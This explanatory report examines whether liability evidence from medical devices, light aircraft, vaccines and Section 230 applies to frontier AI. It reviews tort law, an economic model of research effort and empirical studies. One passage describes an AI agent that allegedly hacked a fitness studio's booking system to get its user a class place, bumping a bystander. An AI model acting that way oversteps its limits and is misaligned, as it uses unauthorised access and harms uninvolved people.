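# Does evidence from product and intermediary liability apply to frontier AI?

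## What does it mean for liability evidence to transfer to frontier AI?

Liability law determines who pays when a product or an activity injures someone. Lawmakers, companies and scholars are arguing over how it should treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Much of the argument relies on analogies to medical implants, light aircraft, vaccines and internet platforms, which all went through earlier fights over liability. Several of those fights ended with Congress shielding the companies, and both sides of the AI debate cite that history.

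One camp expects lawsuits to slow AI, as many people believe they slowed light aircraft and medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines the implant case. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which is in this camp, warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that repeated wins for plaintiffs in cases where users misused a general-purpose tool could "dramatically suppress AI development". It wants lawmakers to consider caps on damages and a time limit on claims, modeled on the federal vaccine program and the 1994 act for light aircraft. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball blames American courts' expansion of liability in the mid-20th century for driving vaccine makers out of the market, and calls the whole project a failure.

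The other camp holds that liability makes products safer without slowing progress much. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) calls the fear of chilled innovation "overstated". He argues that a technology as valuable as AI's enthusiasts expect will attract investment even if its makers pay for the harm it does. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill along these lines, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Both camps make empirical claims, and most of the evidence for them comes from industries other than AI.

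### What tort law does

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Its two purposes, according to *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a review of the economics of liability and AI, are to deter people from injuring others and to compensate the injured. A company that expects to pay for accidents has reason to spend more on precautions as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in damages. Tort law does not require an official to approve those precautions first. Some safety regulation, by contrast, requires a review before a product can be sold, as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs and high-risk medical devices.

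Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, no matter how careful it was. Ball gives the example of a neighbor who is liable when their dog slips through a well-built fence and damages a car. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil argues for applying strict liability to frontier AI, as the law does to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals.

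Negligence and strict liability cover different decisions. Weil points out that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court considering negligence asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects judges to treat AI just as narrowly, checking whether developers followed well-established safety practices but not whether they should have built a system with certain capabilities in the first place. Under strict liability, developers would also have to pay for harm that results from that decision. American courts will probably still start from negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see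 AI as socially useful.

Product liability, the branch of tort law for makers and sellers of defective products, mixes the two rules. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, such as the hairline fracture that makes one soda bottle explode.
- A design defect lies in the blueprint itself, so every unit has it.
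- A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a risk that is not obvious.

Courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. For design defects, most now weigh the product's risks against its benefits, and for warnings they consider what was reasonable, so both standards are close to negligence. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so manufacturing defects would be rare and most claims against a developer would concern design or warnings. "Strict" product liability would therefore help plaintiffs less than its name suggests. Courts also disagree on whether software is a product at all. Sharkey would have them consider mass production and the scale of the risk instead of whether the software is tangible.

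Legislatures can also remove liability. Intermediary immunity protects services from liability for hosting or carrying what other people say or do. The best-known American example is Section 230, a 1996 provision under which the person who posts illegal content is liable for it and the website that hosts it generally is not. However, a16z notes that Section 230 does not protect a platform that helped create the content, or one facing claims under federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

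Evidence from an industry with unconditional immunity is weak evidence about safe harbors, which protect only those who meet stated duties. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball sketches a safe harbor for AI developers who follow industry best practices for security and risk mitigation. A developer that ignored those practices could still sell its products but would have no protection from lawsuits. The threat of losing protection keeps some of the incentive to take care, and unconditional immunity carries no such threat.

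### Who is involved when an AI system causes harm

A man in Australia asked his AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. Axios reported in August 2026 that the agent had allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class.

Several parties can be involved when an agent like this causes harm. A developer trains the underlying model and then releases it or sells access to it. A deployer puts the model to use, in this case by building the agent and offering it to customers. One company can be both developer and deployer. A cloud provider may supply the computers. The user, here the man who wanted the class, gives the instruction. The person who lost the place is a bystander, who has no contract with the developer, the deployer or the user.

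Little was at stake, but it is hard to say who should pay. The user asked for a place in a class and may not have known that a break-in would follow. The deployer might have restricted what the agent could access. The developer, which had presumably never heard of this booking system, might have trained the model to refuse. To win a negligence claim, the bumped customer must show that one of them was careless, and perhaps none of them was. Weil regards that possibility as a gap in current law. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make it even harder to assign liability because the developer may not know who is running its model.

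Developers and their defenders have long argued that developers supply a basic tool. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can end up in a blender or a guided bomb. In a passage quoted in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, he says it makes more sense to regulate the blender rather than the motor. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed to the harm.

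### When a finding transfers

A finding from one industry transfers to another when the second industry shares the conditions that produced it. A general similarity, such as both being powerful technologies, is not enough. Six conditions need checking before anyone applies an earlier result to frontier AI.

Whether liability evidence transfers to frontier AI depends first on who can take precautions. Liability improves safety only if it falls on someone able to prevent the accident. Lawyers call the party who can do so at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Galasso and Luo expect the burden to shift toward producers as AI products grow more autonomous and leave users less to do. They also expect a transitional period when people still have to supervise the machine, and users need some liability so that they stay alert and get proper training. A result from an industry where the manufacturer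 controls nearly everything about safety may not hold where the developer, deployer and user each control a part.

Whether liability evidence transfers also depends on who gets hurt. Harmed customers can switch to a competitor, and the fear of losing them gives a company reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Bystanders can't exert that pressure, as Weil stresses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from those that harm others. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.) If researchers find that liability has only a small effect on safety in an industry whose victims are mostly its customers, market pressure may already have produced much of the safety that liability would otherwise have added. The finding would then be little evidence of how liability would affect the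 safety of an AI agent that harms strangers.

The injured person also has to be able to trace the harm. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers the "black box" AI's primary challenge to tort law because neither the user nor the programmer can see how the system reached its decision. She does not think it defeats every claim. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software. Proof was not always clear in older industries either. Ball's essay begins with a groundskeeper who won a verdict over a weedkiller that regulators consider an unlikely cause of cancer. AI differs from earlier products in degree on this point, and the difference will vary a good deal with the kind of harm.

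Liability also fully deters a company only if the company can pay the damages. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot cover what it might owe. If a company has $10 billion in assets, an accident that does $100 billion of harm costs it no more than one that does $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the extra $90 billion. Insurance could fill part of the gap, but Galasso and Luo warned in their 2019 review that the market for it may be undeveloped or missing in the early stages of AI. The Future of Life Institute claims that a single failure of today's most powerful models could cause losses greater than any insurer can absorb. Findings about ordinary accidents at solvent companies may not hold at that scale.

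Other regulation can change the effect of liability. Makers of high-risk medical devices need FDA approval before they sell, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices which pass the agency's strictest review are largely exempt from liability under state law. Studies of devices therefore measure the effects of liability where a regulator is also at work, or has partly replaced it. Without a regulator, lawsuits might prevent more accidents, since more would be left to prevent, but they might also become less predictable, since juries would have no official standard to consult. AI regulation varies by jurisdiction. The European Union has begun enforcing its AI Act, while Axios found AI-specific legislation in the United States still moving slowly at the federal level.

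Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. Patents cover many inventions that are never sold, while product launches show what reaches the market, including trivial updates. Research spending measures effort, and accident reports depend on someone filing them. Some studies cover companies facing a higher risk of lawsuits and others cover companies already in court, and these situations can push a company in different directions. An AI developer's progress shows up mostly in new models and services, so a result about patents is probably only a rough guide to it.

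### Innovation and safety need separate answers

Liability could both slow new products and make them safer, or it could do neither. A16z's warnings are mainly about the pace of innovation and Weil's hopes are mainly about safety, so evidence that supports one doesn't necessarily refute the other. A study has to measure both innovation and safety to assess the trade-off between them. Galasso and Luo's 2019 review covers only innovation, as they note.

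Even innovation does not move in a single direction. Galasso and Luo show why with a small model. A company sells an old technology O and may develop a new one, N. Each brings an expected profit b and a probability r of injuring someone, and an injury costs the company H on average in lawsuits and lost reputation. Expected profit after liability is b − rH. The company chooses an effort x, which is also its probability of success, at a research cost of x²/2. Its best choice is then

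x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H.

More liability reduces effort if the new technology is riskier than the old one, because the second term is then negative, and increases effort if the new technology is safer. For example, with a profit advantage of 0.2, doubling H from 0.5 to 1 lowers effort from 0.1 to zero if the new technology is riskier by 0.2, and raises it from 0.3 to 0.4 if it is safer by 0.2.

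The disagreement over AI is partly about the size of the terms in this formula. Weil's argument that developers will invest anyway assumes in effect that the profit term is very large. If so, liability would change the decision on few projects. Those who fear a chilling effect have in mind marginal projects with modest profits, or an H so large that it outweighs the other terms. Startups, a16z's main concern, have fewer resources to withstand a large H.

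It is also uncertain whether liability would make frontier AI safer. Sharkey argues that lawsuits bring out information about a product's dangers, because companies that expect claims keep testing and monitoring after release. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, worries that liability could instead suppress this information. Society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, and a developer that fears liability may choose not to investigate those risks or disclose them. On this view, liability without regulation is inadequate and in some respects perverse. Accident counts alone would reveal the problem only late, because a risk that nobody investigated doesn't show up in them until it causes harm.

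### How much evidence there is

There is little empirical evidence on how liability affects innovation. In 1991 Peter Huber and Robert Litan assembled experts on the five sectors where they expected liability to matter most. The experts relied mainly on surveys and historical cases and came nowhere near a consensus. Their main point of agreement was that they lacked data. Almost three decades later, Galasso and Luo still called the empirical work "scarce". Their review discusses three large-sample studies: one of research spending at big American manufacturers in the early 1980s, one of state limits on malpractice damages and medical device patenting, and one of implant patenting after raw-material suppliers were sued.

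Newer studies add detail but cover few new industries. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) examines what device makers did after the *Riegel* ruling. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024; published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026) follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and again describes the evidence as scarce. Of these five studies, four concern medical devices, and the same two scholars wrote three of them. Research on vaccines and light aircraft broadens the evidence somewhat. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo wrote that "surprisingly little empirical evidence" supports the belief that liability chills innovation, but that may be because so few researchers have looked for it.

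None of the five studies covers AI developers. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and other alleged harms from ChatGPT. These are far too few and too recent for a statistical study, so the nearest substitute is expert opinion. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists had little optimism that the measures would make a catastrophe less likely, and by the end they were more skeptical that most of the measures were feasible.

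## What did lawsuits and legal shields do to devices, aircraft and vaccines?

Galasso and Luo's formula for research effort helps sort the evidence, because it shows when liability stops a project and when it hardly matters. Galasso and Luo derive it from a single decision. A company that succeeds in developing the new technology N earns the profit b_N minus an expected liability cost of r_N·H. If it fails, it keeps selling the old technology O and earns b_O − r_O·H. It succeeds with probability x and pays x²/2 for the research, so it chooses x to maximize

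x(b_N − r_N·H) + (1 − x)(b_O − r_O·H) − x²/2.

One more unit of effort adds the gap between the two technologies' net profits and costs x in extra research. The company stops where the two are equal:

x* = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)·H.

If the new technology is riskier by 0.2 and H is 0.5, liability subtracts 0.1 from the company's effort. If the new technology's profit advantage was 0.1, effort falls to zero and the company abandons the project. If the advantage was 0.6, effort falls only to 0.5, and H would have to rise sixfold, to 3, before the company gave up.

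The largest developers' flagship models probably resemble the second project, since those companies expect very large profits from being ahead. Models that developers give away for others to run, and specialized models with small markets, may resemble the first. A liability rule could therefore end some smaller projects while leaving competition among the biggest labs almost unchanged.

The formula fits AI poorly in two ways. It uses the same H for both technologies, but a more capable model may do more damage per accident. If a new model halves the chance of an accident and triples the cost of each one, its expected liability rises by half. The formula also assumes that the company can pay H, which a judgment-proof company cannot. Even full insurance doesn't reduce H to zero, because a lawsuit also takes up staff time and hurts the company's reputation.

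### What companies spent on research

In 1993, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers' expected liability insurance costs with their spending on research and development (R&D), using data from 1980 to 1984. Companies with higher liability costs spent more on R&D as long as those costs were low or moderate. At the average level of liability cost, the estimated increase in R&D relative to sales was 15%. The relationship turned negative only when liability costs were very high.

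The increase was mainly in research on products, not manufacturing processes. Galasso and Luo report that Viscusi and Moore took this as a sign that companies were redesigning products for safety. That fits the formula, in which liability encourages research into safer replacements.

The evidence is a correlation, though, and causation could partly run the other way. Inventive companies may attract more claims because their products are new. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, and he concedes that "sorting out causality remains difficult". He is also far more pessimistic about the results than Galasso and Luo are. He thinks the results don't support the textbook claim that higher liability makes products safer, and that they suggest courts dislike new technology.

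His own experiment with state court judges supports that suspicion. He asked them to choose, on a drug company's behalf, between two drugs used in medical scans. The old drug had a well-known 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the patient. The best estimate for the new drug was lower, at 1 in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. 57% of the judges preferred to market the old drug. They explained that companies get less blame for familiar hazards than for newly emerging ones.

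Frontier AI has this kind of uncertain risk, so developers have reason to worry about how a court would judge it. Viscusi's article also finds that jurors tend to punish companies for analyzing a risk and deciding to accept it, which is probably more troubling for developers. In one case, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim, after Chrysler had weighed the cost of changing a minivan door latch. The change would have cost $100,000 in retooling and 50 cents per vehicle. In an experiment, mock jurors awarded punitive damages even when the company had followed the federal traffic safety agency's method for weighing lives against costs.

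A frontier developer that tests a model, finds a dangerous ability and releases it anyway with safeguards would leave a similar record. Evidence from older industries therefore gives some support to Ramakrishnan's fear that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. A safe harbor that required testing could offset this effect, as long as plaintiffs couldn't use the test results to prove recklessness.

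Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that suggests legal shields can reduce deaths. They compared states that limited liability with states that did not, and linked the limits to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths from 1981 to 2000, excluding motor vehicle accidents. Other differences between the states could have affected the result, and a total for all these accidents does not show which products became safer. The study still gives reason to doubt that more liability always means fewer deaths.

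Liability costs may have been high enough to discourage contraceptive research. In an encyclopedia entry, Viscusi cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report, which found that the United States was ten years behind Europe in developing new methods and partly blamed rising liability costs. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year on a successful defense. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, in which Galasso and Luo review their own and others' research, lists conditions under which this chilling effect is likely to dominate: exceptionally high damages, few affordable ways to make the product safer, and very unpredictable courts. Frontier AI arguably meets the last condition already. It would meet the first after a catastrophe, but a dozen lawsuits against a company the size of OpenAI fall far short of exceptionally high damages.

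### What device makers did when patients sued

Viscusi and Moore measured how companies respond to the risk of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo studied how companies respond once lawsuits begin, which can be different. A company facing a lawsuit might release a safer replacement sooner because the old product is now costing it money. It might also hold back because the case takes up cash and attention, or because it does not yet know what safety standard will emerge.

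The study uses data on 37 multidistrict litigations over medical devices, containing 215,483 individual cases. Multidistrict litigation gathers similar federal lawsuits before one judge for the stages before trial. Sixteen of the 45 companies were defendants, and the lawsuits concerned only 28 of the 2,089 narrow categories into which the FDA sorts their devices. The study measures new products by counting applications to the FDA to sell a device.

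The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Here it compares a company's applications in a category before, during and after litigation with applications in categories where nobody was suing. In years without active litigation, a defendant had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a category that plaintiffs targeted at some point. The chance fell by about 40% during litigation, to roughly 22%.

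Litigation lasted about seven years on average. Applications dropped quickly, stayed low until the litigation ended, and were back at their earlier level from about the second year afterward. Other companies in the same category also slowed down, by about half as much. The defendants' other product lines, including those most similar to the litigated devices, did not suffer, and the companies did not cut back on patenting.

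A seven-year delay harms patients if the delayed device would have helped them. Part of the delay seems to have come from legal tactics rather than engineering. Lawyers tell defendants to be careful about redesigning a product during a case, since plaintiffs may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Applications stayed low throughout both long and short lawsuits, which suggests that companies were waiting for the case to end. Galasso and Luo propose faster proceedings as one remedy.

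The 40% drop remained after controlling for recalls, and it did not depend on whether the defendant lost. But comparing only devices in very similar technical classes halved the estimate and left it only marginally significant. Two other tests, which used changes in regulation as a source of variation in lawsuits, produced larger estimates than the original. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

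The study also found signs that devices became safer. Devices introduced during litigation later had fewer reported problems than those introduced before, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reports. Both figures were lower still for devices introduced after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so some of the drop in reports could reflect less use. Doctors might also have avoided litigated types of device for their sickest patients.

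Patents offer a check that does not depend on usage. During litigation, defendants were more likely to file patents whose titles or abstracts mentioned safety or product failures, and such patents made up a larger share of all their patents. That share returned to normal afterward. Litigation slowed the arrival of new devices, but those that arrived were probably safer, so both sides of the AI debate can cite this study.

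### How regulation changed the effect of lawsuits

Device lawsuits also depended on public information about injuries. Manufacturers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a searchable public database. But from 1999 to 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 types of device send summaries to a separate, unpublished database. That database collected 5.8 million reports before Kaiser Health News drew attention to it in 2019.

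This accident of record-keeping let Galasso and Luo test whether publicity affects litigation. Companies with more public reports about their devices were more likely to be sued, while additional reports in the hidden database made no difference. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public records for patterns of injury, and they could not build cases on reports they had never seen.

The result matters for AI policy because a law that requires developers to report incidents publicly would probably bring more lawsuits, and so increase whatever effects liability has on safety and innovation. Requiring confidential reports to a regulator may improve the regulator's knowledge without making lawsuits more likely. Lawmakers who design a reporting rule are therefore also deciding about liability, even if the rule never mentions lawsuits.

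The Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel* also changed the link between lawsuits and innovation. It protects devices that pass premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The argument for preemption is that the FDA has weighed a device's benefits to all patients against its risks, while a jury sees one injured patient. The protection does not cover devices that enter the market through a lighter review, in which the maker only shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court declined to block a state claim over a prescription drug.

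After *Riegel*, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over risky devices that went through the lighter procedure. Among the approved devices, litigation was also no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining cases mostly concerned manufacturing mistakes, which a company can fix without redesigning the device.

Preemption is an attractive precedent for AI developers, who could face 50 different sets of state rules. But *Riegel* protects a device because an agency has examined that device and its evidence. The Court did not consider the lighter procedure enough, even though it is also a safety check. By the same reasoning, a federal law that blocked state claims against AI developers without requiring a review of their models would give them the protection device makers received without the agency review it depended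 on. Galasso and Luo warn that creating such a review has its own risk, because agencies may know too little about a young technology to set good standards, and a bad standard may be hard to change.

### Safety research without liability

Companies sometimes invest in safety when no court holds them responsible. In October 2009 a large Los Angeles medical center disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. Over two years, the New York Times published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents. The FDA found that the scanners' makers, GE Healthcare and Toshiba, had not broken its rules. Hospitals had mostly set up the machines incorrectly, and courts cleared the manufacturers of liability.

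The manufacturers nevertheless changed their research. Galasso and Luo report in the Brookings article that patent applications related to radiation safety rose by more than 100%, relative to those for other radiation diagnostic technology, between 2005–09 and 2010–15. Companies with no connection to the accidents contributed to the increase. All the major producers returned to a method of constructing images that had long been set aside. It was slower and produced images that looked different from those radiologists were used to, but in some uses it cut the radiation dose by 80 to 90%.

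Demand from doctors drove the change. They had tended to underestimate how much radiation a scan involved, and before the accidents they had mostly asked for better and faster images, which the companies supplied. After the news coverage, they wanted safer machines.

This is good evidence that reputation can provide much of the incentive for safety that liability does, but it comes from a setting that suited reputation well. A radiation dose is a single number that hospitals can compare before they buy, and no such number exists for the chance that an AI model will help someone attack a power grid. The hospitals were also buying safety for their own patients. A business choosing an AI agent may care about a leak of its own data but much less about damage to a stranger's computer.

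The scanner study is therefore little evidence about harm to bystanders, and the device litigation study does not measure such harm either.

### The 1994 shield for light aircraft

Light aircraft are part of general aviation, which covers most civilian flying outside the airlines. Many of these planes stay in use for decades, and before 1994 their makers could be sued over a crash no matter how old the plane was. The pilots' association AOPA recalls a $4.5 million lawsuit against Cessna and several parts makers after a drunk pilot crashed, and says such cases were not uncommon in the 1980s and early 1990s.

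Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. It is a statute of repose, so its time limit depends on the age of the plane rather than the date of the accident. Once a plane is 18 years old, people can generally no longer sue its manufacturer over a crash, even if a design defect caused it. AVweb's *GARA* estimates that the act immediately covered about 75% of the general aviation aircraft certificated in the United States. Kreindler's *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, a law firm's guide, describes exceptions to the act. A manufacturer that knowingly concealed required safety information is not protected if the concealed facts contributed to the accident, and a new component starts its own 18-year period.

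Manufacturers regard the act as a triumph. According to *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), a law review article, American makers went from "all but defunct" to employing large numbers of workers and selling a sizable number of new light aircraft within 15 years. The article also says the act has frustrated crash victims and their lawyers.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the act's effect from those of other changes, including a long economic expansion in the 1990s. The act also gave most of its immediate relief on planes that companies had sold long before, while a buyer of a new plane could still sue for 18 years. If the act did revive the industry, it may have done so by reducing liability costs on old planes, which freed money that companies could spend on building new ones. That mechanism differs from the one in Galasso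 and Luo's formula, where the fear of future claims discourages a riskier invention.

AI developers carry hardly any such burden from the past. ChatGPT dates from November 2022, and companies replace their leading models within months. If applied to AI, the aircraft act's 18-year limit on claims would protect almost no model still in use. A limit of two or three years would matter more, but the aircraft evidence would be little help in judging it, because Congress left those early years of a plane's life fully open to lawsuits. A16z, which proposes a time limit modeled on the act, needs some other justification for whatever number of years it picks.

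In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the 18-year cutoff to study how the end of manufacturers' liability affected accidents and the behavior of owners and pilots. "Moral hazard" is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. If crash victims or their families can collect from the manufacturer, pilots and owners have somewhat less financial reason to prevent crashes.

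The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% after manufacturers' liability ended, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). According to the paper's abstract, quoted by Mother Jones (2013), owners retired older aircraft, and pilots flew less at night and wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Modest changes in how much and how people flew explain most of the drop, so part of the safety gain came from people forgoing flights they would otherwise have taken.

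The study cannot show that shielding manufacturers makes products safer. As Tabarrok explains in the Marginal Revolution post, the makers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so they could not respond to the new law by making the planes safer or more dangerous. This let the researchers isolate the behavior of owners and pilots, but it leaves open how a manufacturer would design a new plane if it expected never to pay for a crash.

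Unlike those aircraft makers, developers of closed AI models, which customers reach through the developer's servers, can change a model's behavior or withdraw it at any time. Removing their liability would remove a reason to use that control. A developer that has released an open model is closer to the maker of a 20-year-old Cessna because it can't recall the copies, although it could have made a different decision before the release.

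The finding about pilots also depends on who gets hurt. A careless pilot may die in the crash, so pilots had a strong reason to be careful once nobody else would pay. By contrast, the man whose AI agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system kept his own place in the class. Shielding the developer would not make users like him more careful unless the law held them responsible for what their agents did to other people. Helland and Tabarrok's result therefore supports keeping some liability on users and deployers, at least where they have real control over the risk, but it gives little support for removing liability from developers.

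### The vaccine shield and its fund

Congress took a different approach with vaccines. According to Galasso and Luo, the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limits drug companies' liability and creates a no-fault compensation system for people injured by vaccines. Under a no-fault system, claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

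The vaccine act gave injured people another way to seek compensation, whereas the aircraft act removed a defendant and gave crash victims nothing in exchange. The vaccine act is therefore the more relevant model for protecting AI developers without leaving injured people to bear their losses, and it could also reduce legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), two critics of product liability, estimate that getting one dollar to the victim of a product accident through the courts takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They add that insurance often already covers some or all of a victim's losses, so compensation from lawsuits is worth less than it seems.

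However, a fund loses some of the safety incentive that lawsuits create. If every manufacturer pays the same amount into it regardless of its record, a company saves nothing by making a safer product. Vaccine makers still face pressure from the FDA, which reviews each vaccine before sale and can act afterward. An AI fund without a comparable regulator would compensate victims but do little to prevent further injuries, unless it charged riskier developers more. That would require rating each developer's risk, which is hard when nobody fully understands the models.

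Running the fund would be harder too. People usually know which vaccine they received and when. Researchers can compare illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and a fund can use the results to decide which injuries to cover. But someone who loses money in a fraud may never learn that an AI model wrote the messages. A fund limited to one kind of AI harm with good records, such as injuries from AI-guided medical equipment, would be easier to run than one for frontier AI in general.

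The act provides limited evidence about innovation because it changed liability and compensation at the same time. A rise in vaccine research after 1986 would not by itself show that fear of lawsuits had been holding companies back. Economist Amy Finkelstein stressed in a 2004 study of the vaccine industry that a policy's effect on later research can matter as much to its costs and benefits as its immediate effect on users. Judging the vaccine shield only by childhood vaccination rates or vaccine prices could therefore miss vaccines that companies developed years later because of it. Similarly, an AI shield could look harmless in its first years because the models it encouraged had not yet hurt anyone.

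### How well the device evidence fits frontier AI

The three industries have several things in common that frontier AI lacks.

| Industry | Official check before sale | Uses | People most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk medical devices | FDA premarket approval | Specific medical purposes | Patients |
| Light aircraft | Federal certification | Flying | Pilots and passengers |
| Vaccines | FDA approval | Preventing specific diseases | Recipients |
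| Frontier AI | No general federal requirement in the United States | Almost any task on a computer | Users and strangers |

The range of uses matters most when applying the innovation results to AI. Galasso and Luo's most reassuring finding is that the slowdown in new devices stayed within narrow product categories. A company in court over a hip implant could keep launching pacemakers. An AI developer may have one flagship model that writes software, answers medical questions and talks to lonely teenagers. If a lawsuit over one of those uses made the developer delay the next version, the delay would affect every other use too.

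The developer could also respond more narrowly by restricting conversations with teenagers and releasing everything else on schedule, much as the device companies kept working on their other products. How common each response is will depend on whether the alleged defect lies in a feature the developer can switch off or in how it trained the whole model. Harms from chatbots marketed as companions look easier to contain than harms from a model's general skill at hacking.

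A device maker can also wait out seven years of litigation and still have a useful hip implant to sell, but a frontier AI developer that held back its models for that long would fall behind the frontier. Developers would probably keep releasing models and accept the legal risk of redesigning a product during a case, so the 40% slowdown may overstate how much lawsuits would slow AI releases. It could understate the effect on a small developer that has only one product and cannot afford to fight for years, because the device study covers leading companies.

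In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Catherine Sharkey (2024) argues that medical products are still the best starting point for applying product liability to AI. Some critics say that AI systems change too much after release for product liability to handle. Sharkey replies that knowledge about a drug also changes after release, because clinical trials cover relatively few people and doctors discover further risks and benefits once a much larger and more varied population takes the drug. A company that learns of a new danger should take the evidence to the FDA, and if it doesn't, patients can sue. Their lawsuits bring out information that regulators can use to improve the rules.

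She argues that liability is especially useful before regulators know enough to write good rules. She cites hydraulic fracturing, which extracts oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. Its risks to groundwater and health were uncertain when it began. Waiting for complete knowledge also has drawbacks. While the FDA took years to settle its approach to consumer genetic tests, 23andMe built a large private database that may have given it a lasting advantage over competitors.

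Sharkey also addresses AI systems whose behavior depends partly on the user's instructions. When someone else alters a product after sale, courts already look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In a 2019 asbestos case, *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the Supreme Court justices split 6–3 over which company that was, but the majority and the dissent used the same test. A court could apply this test to a developer and a user without working out exactly how the model produced its output.

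Other scholars prefer negligence or malpractice standards to product liability, though these approaches overlap with it more than their names suggest. Ryan Abbott favors negligence, partly because he fears that strict liability would slow the adoption of machines that are safer than people. Sharkey replies that the usual test for design defects already resembles negligence. Bryan Choi wants courts to treat AI developers more like professionals accused of malpractice. He objects that under product liability, courts examine the finished system and neglect the human decisions behind it. Sharkey answers that choices about training data and testing can be evidence of a defective design.

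Jim Dempsey's objection is harder to answer. Writing about software security, he argues that developers need a clear standard of care, and that judges deciding one case at a time will produce it slowly and inconsistently. Sharkey says Dempsey overlooks the information lawsuits bring out. That is true, but the information has to arrive in time to be useful. If AI cases last as long as device cases, a verdict will often concern a model the developer retired years earlier. Internal documents may come out sooner, when the parties exchange evidence before trial, and a lesson about testing practices would stay useful longer than one about a particular model.

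The device record supports Sharkey's view that liability and regulation work best together. It gives less support to the idea that liability could achieve the same results alone, because public FDA reports helped lawyers find the cases and the agency reviewed the redesigned products before they went on sale. No device study has tested product liability without incident reports or safety reviews, so this evidence does not show how product liability for AI would work in a country that had neither.

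Sharkey herself notes that many of the algorithmic harms scholars discuss most, such as reputational damage, are not classic product injuries, which usually involve distinct physical harm. The device evidence applies best when an AI system injures an identifiable person in a way that doctors or investigators can document. The lawsuits over deaths after conversations with ChatGPT come fairly close to this, although proving what caused a suicide is harder than finding a broken implant.

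## Does the evidence on platform immunity apply to what a model writes and does?

Many of the harms people blame on AI come from words and pictures, and the closest American precedent for those harms is Section 230, enacted in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines that term as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An online restaurant guide therefore has immunity for a customer's libelous review, but not for one written by its own staff.

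The words "in part" matter for AI because a service that helped create something illegal can't claim immunity just because a user also helped. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Roommates.com, which required people looking for a room to disclose their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them by their answers. The court refused immunity for the required questions and the matching, but granted it for an open comment box where users wrote whatever they liked. A company without immunity has to defend itself but can still win, as Roommates.com did four years later when the court decided that federal housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

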